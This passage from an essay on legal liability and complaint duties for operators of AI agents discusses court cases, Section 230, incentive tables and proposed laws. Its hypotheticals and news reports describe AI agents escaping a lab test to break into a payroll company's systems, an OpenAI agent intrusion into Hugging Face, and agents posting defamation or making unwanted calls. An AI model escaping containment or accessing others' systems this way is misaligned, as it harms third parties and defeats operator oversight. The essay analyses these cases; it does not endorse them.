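The first three would mostly help governments supervise AI companies. Only the last two would do much for a victim who wants to sue, and neither would require an operator to answer a complaint.

### What a recorded complaint changes in court

In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court held that a jury could find a tavern owner responsible for publishing a defamatory message about a woman because the tavern had left it up after her husband complained. A customer had presumably written the message on the toilet wall. The husband phoned and told the bartender to remove it within 30 minutes. The bartender said he was busy and would get around to it, and the message was still there when the husband came to look.

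A complaint to an agent's operator can have the same effect. Once it arrives, the operator knows what the agent is doing, and letting it continue is their own choice. In a 2020 case about faulty trades between two computer programs, a Singapore court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, according to IMDA. If courts treated AI agents this way, operators could plead ignorance of almost everything an agent decided later. A complaint makes that much harder, because it informs the operator while the agent is still running.

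Sometimes knowledge affects the amount of compensation directly. Under the US law on automated calls, the clinic could claim $500 for each call an AI voice made to its urgent line without consent, and a court can award up to three times as much for calls made knowingly. If an operator made ten calls before the clinic complained and 30 afterwards, the most a court could award might rise from $20,000 to $50,000:

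10 × $500 + 30 × $1,500 = $50,000

A complaint can also save evidence. In the United States, people who can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and courts can punish those who destroy them. The clinic should therefore give the operator and the vendor the times of the calls and ask them to preserve their logs. Otherwise, a vendor may delete the text within 30 days, long before a subpoena arrives.

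Knowledge of other companies' incidents may count too. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, thinks only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could say it didn't know this might happen. That seems persuasive for large laboratories, which follow each other's incidents closely, but less so for someone running an agent at home.

A recorded complaint doesn't prove that the agent did what the complainant says, and a vague one may not tell the operator enough to act on. The law treats an employer as knowing what an employee learned at work, but this may not extend to software, so an operator could argue that it didn't know about a complaint only the agent had read. The complainant should therefore keep any acknowledgement that names a person.

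In the United States, complaining to a platform usually doesn't make it liable. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what others post, and courts have held since 1997 that this remains true after a complaint. European platforms can lose their protection if they learn of illegal content and don't remove it promptly. Section 230 doesn't cover a person's own content, so to use it, an agent's operator would have to argue that somebody else produced the agent's writing, and it is hard to see who that would be.

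### Why an operator might avoid complaints

An operator may prefer not to receive complaints if a complaint proves that it knew about the harm. Suppose an agent does $400,000 of harm a year when nobody can complain, and a complaint channel would cut this to $100,000 and cost $50,000 a year to run. The channel is clearly worthwhile for society. Suppose also that victims recover only 5% of their losses without the channel, because they can't prove what the operator knew, and 30% with it. The operator would then pay $20,000 in compensation without the channel and $30,000 with it, even though its agent would do a quarter as much harm.

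Several changes to the law could alter this, and the table compares them using invented figures:

| Rule | Compensation without a channel | Compensation with a channel | What the operator gains from the channel, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove that the operator knew | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$60,000 |
| Acting promptly on complaints protects the operator, so victims recover 5% | $20,000 | $5,000 | −$35,000 |
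| An operator without a channel counts as having known, so victims recover 30% | $120,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| The operator is liable whatever it knew, and victims recover 50% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, ignoring everyone is still cheaper for operators even if the law protects those who respond promptly, as copyright law does for platforms. Treating operators as if they knew about the harm works better. US courts already do something similar in cases of wilful blindness, where a defendant suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a victim would struggle to prove that an operator left out a complaints address to avoid learning about harm.

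The AI Agent Accountability Act would partly address this. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill as covering developers who fail to install reasonable safeguards and who knew or should have known that their agents could hack. "Should have known" means ignorance is no defence if a careful company would have found out. However, the bill covers only hacking, and its test for operators requires actual knowledge, so an operator who avoided complaints might still benefit from not knowing.

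Strict liability, meaning liability without fault, goes furthest. The operator's knowledge would be irrelevant, so the operator would gain nothing by avoiding complaints. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants strict liability for the most powerful models because victims "can't prove what they can't see" inside a laboratory. IMDA's group also discussed a version in which one company compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. This would spare someone like the bookkeeper a dispute between Northgate, its software supplier and a model vendor. However, the group warned that strict liability could become too broad and encourage other people to be careless.

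American courts generally don't accept a repair made after an injury as proof of earlier negligence, so operators have less reason than they may think to fear that correcting an agent after a complaint will be treated as an admission of fault.

### A translator and an anonymous hobbyist

Suppose an anonymous hobbyist's agent publishes a blog post falsely claiming that a translator in Ohio forged her certificates, and two clients leave her. She saves the page and asks the blog's host to forward a complaint to the account holder and to preserve its records.

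If the hobbyist reads the complaint and deletes the post, the harmed person may not need the law. If nobody answers, the host can choose to remove the post, but Section 230 prevents her from suing it for refusing. She can then file a John Doe lawsuit against the hobbyist. Her claim is better than Shambaugh thought his was, because the accusation is false and has cost her money. Even so, identifying the hobbyist could easily take three to six months and cost several thousand dollars, and getting a final order to remove the post could take more than a year. The hobbyist may also live abroad or have no money.

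If she lived in Germany, she could send the host a notice under the Digital Services Act. The host would have to decide on it and would risk liability if it left up a post it knew was illegal. For someone who mainly wants a post removed, sending a notice is much more useful than the right to sue an unknown person.

### A payroll company and a known laboratory

Suppose a laboratory's agents escape from a test and enter the systems of a small payroll company, and the laboratory tells the company two weeks later. The company knows whom to sue, and the laboratory has money, lawyers and detailed logs, but finding a law that applies is harder.

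The federal hacking law lets victims with at least $5,000 of losses sue for compensation and a court order to stop the conduct. But it covers intentional access, and nobody at the laboratory intended the agents to break in. It also expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, with nobody liable for it today (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

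A negligence claim looks more promising. In California, the laboratory couldn't use the agents' autonomy as a defense, and after July 2026 it would have trouble arguing that such an escape was unforeseeable. The payroll company would need to show damage to its systems or data, because a court might treat the cost of investigating as a purely financial loss. If the laboratory has already stopped the test, a judge would have little reason to issue an emergency order. The company may do best to use the law to demand the logs and negotiate a settlement.

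A public official can ask for more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards. One of Bonta's claims is public nuisance, which private parties can bring in California only if they suffered special harm. The payroll company might qualify, but the clinic's patients and the people who got stray texts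 probably wouldn't.

### Is liability enough, or do operators need a specific duty?

The Trump administration favours liability over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. An operator who expects to pay for harm has a reason to learn of it early and can choose a channel that suits the agent. A voice agent might need a phone line, while an agent that posts articles needs someone who can delete them. A regulator would struggle to write one rule for both, and operators could satisfy a badly written rule with an address that nobody checks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes Ohm telling senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable". Insurers could also require a working channel before they cover an agent.

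This argument depends on victims being able to sue and win, which is doubtful at present. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies must be. The Trump administration doesn't seem content to wait for the courts. On 9 October its AI task force told companies that they must "immediately disclose" incidents and repair any harm, but it didn't specify what would happen if they failed to. Ohm wants Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

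The case for a specific duty to respond to complaints is strongest when each person's loss is small or the harm is fast. Nobody will hire a lawyer over one unwanted text, even if an agent sends 20,000 of them. A bookkeeper who could miss out on a job because of an agent's emails needs a decision before they go out that afternoon, and compensation in two years won't get her the job. A regulator can also test compliance before anyone suffers harm, by sending a complaint at night and timing the response. California already sets time limits of this kind for driverless cars, though only emergency officials can use them. After AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", Senator Andy Kim said the government could not rely on voluntary promises.

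A duty to answer complaints would be hard on someone running an agent at home, who can't staff a phone line all night, and a regulator with few inspectors may never find operators who ignore it. It would make sense to apply the duty first to commercial operators and vendors. They seem to need this duty as well as liability, because damages alone give them little reason to answer complaints that are urgent but too small to sue over. The US law on automated calls combines duty and liability fairly well. It sets a clear rule and a fixed sum for each violation, so victims don't have to prove the size of their loss.

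Neither approach works if nobody can find the owner. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, points out that California knew whom to sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI. An untraceable operator pays nothing under any of the four rules in the earlier calculation, and a regulator can't fine them either. The law then has to work through somebody who can be found, such as the vendor or the company that hosts the agent.

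American law makes it difficult to force a host to take down an agent's posts. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment over defamatory Yelp reviews after the reviewer failed to respond, and a court ordered Yelp to remove them. California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from the order. Trademark law offers a possible model for dealing with missing owners. Since 1999, Congress has let trademark owners bring a case against an internet domain name itself if they can't find or sue the person who registered it, and the court can cancel or transfer the name. A similar law for agents could let a judge suspend an unclaimed agent's account after a public notice had given its owner a few days to come forward. The law would need an exception to Section 230, and it still couldn't stop an agent running on a machine that nobody can locate.
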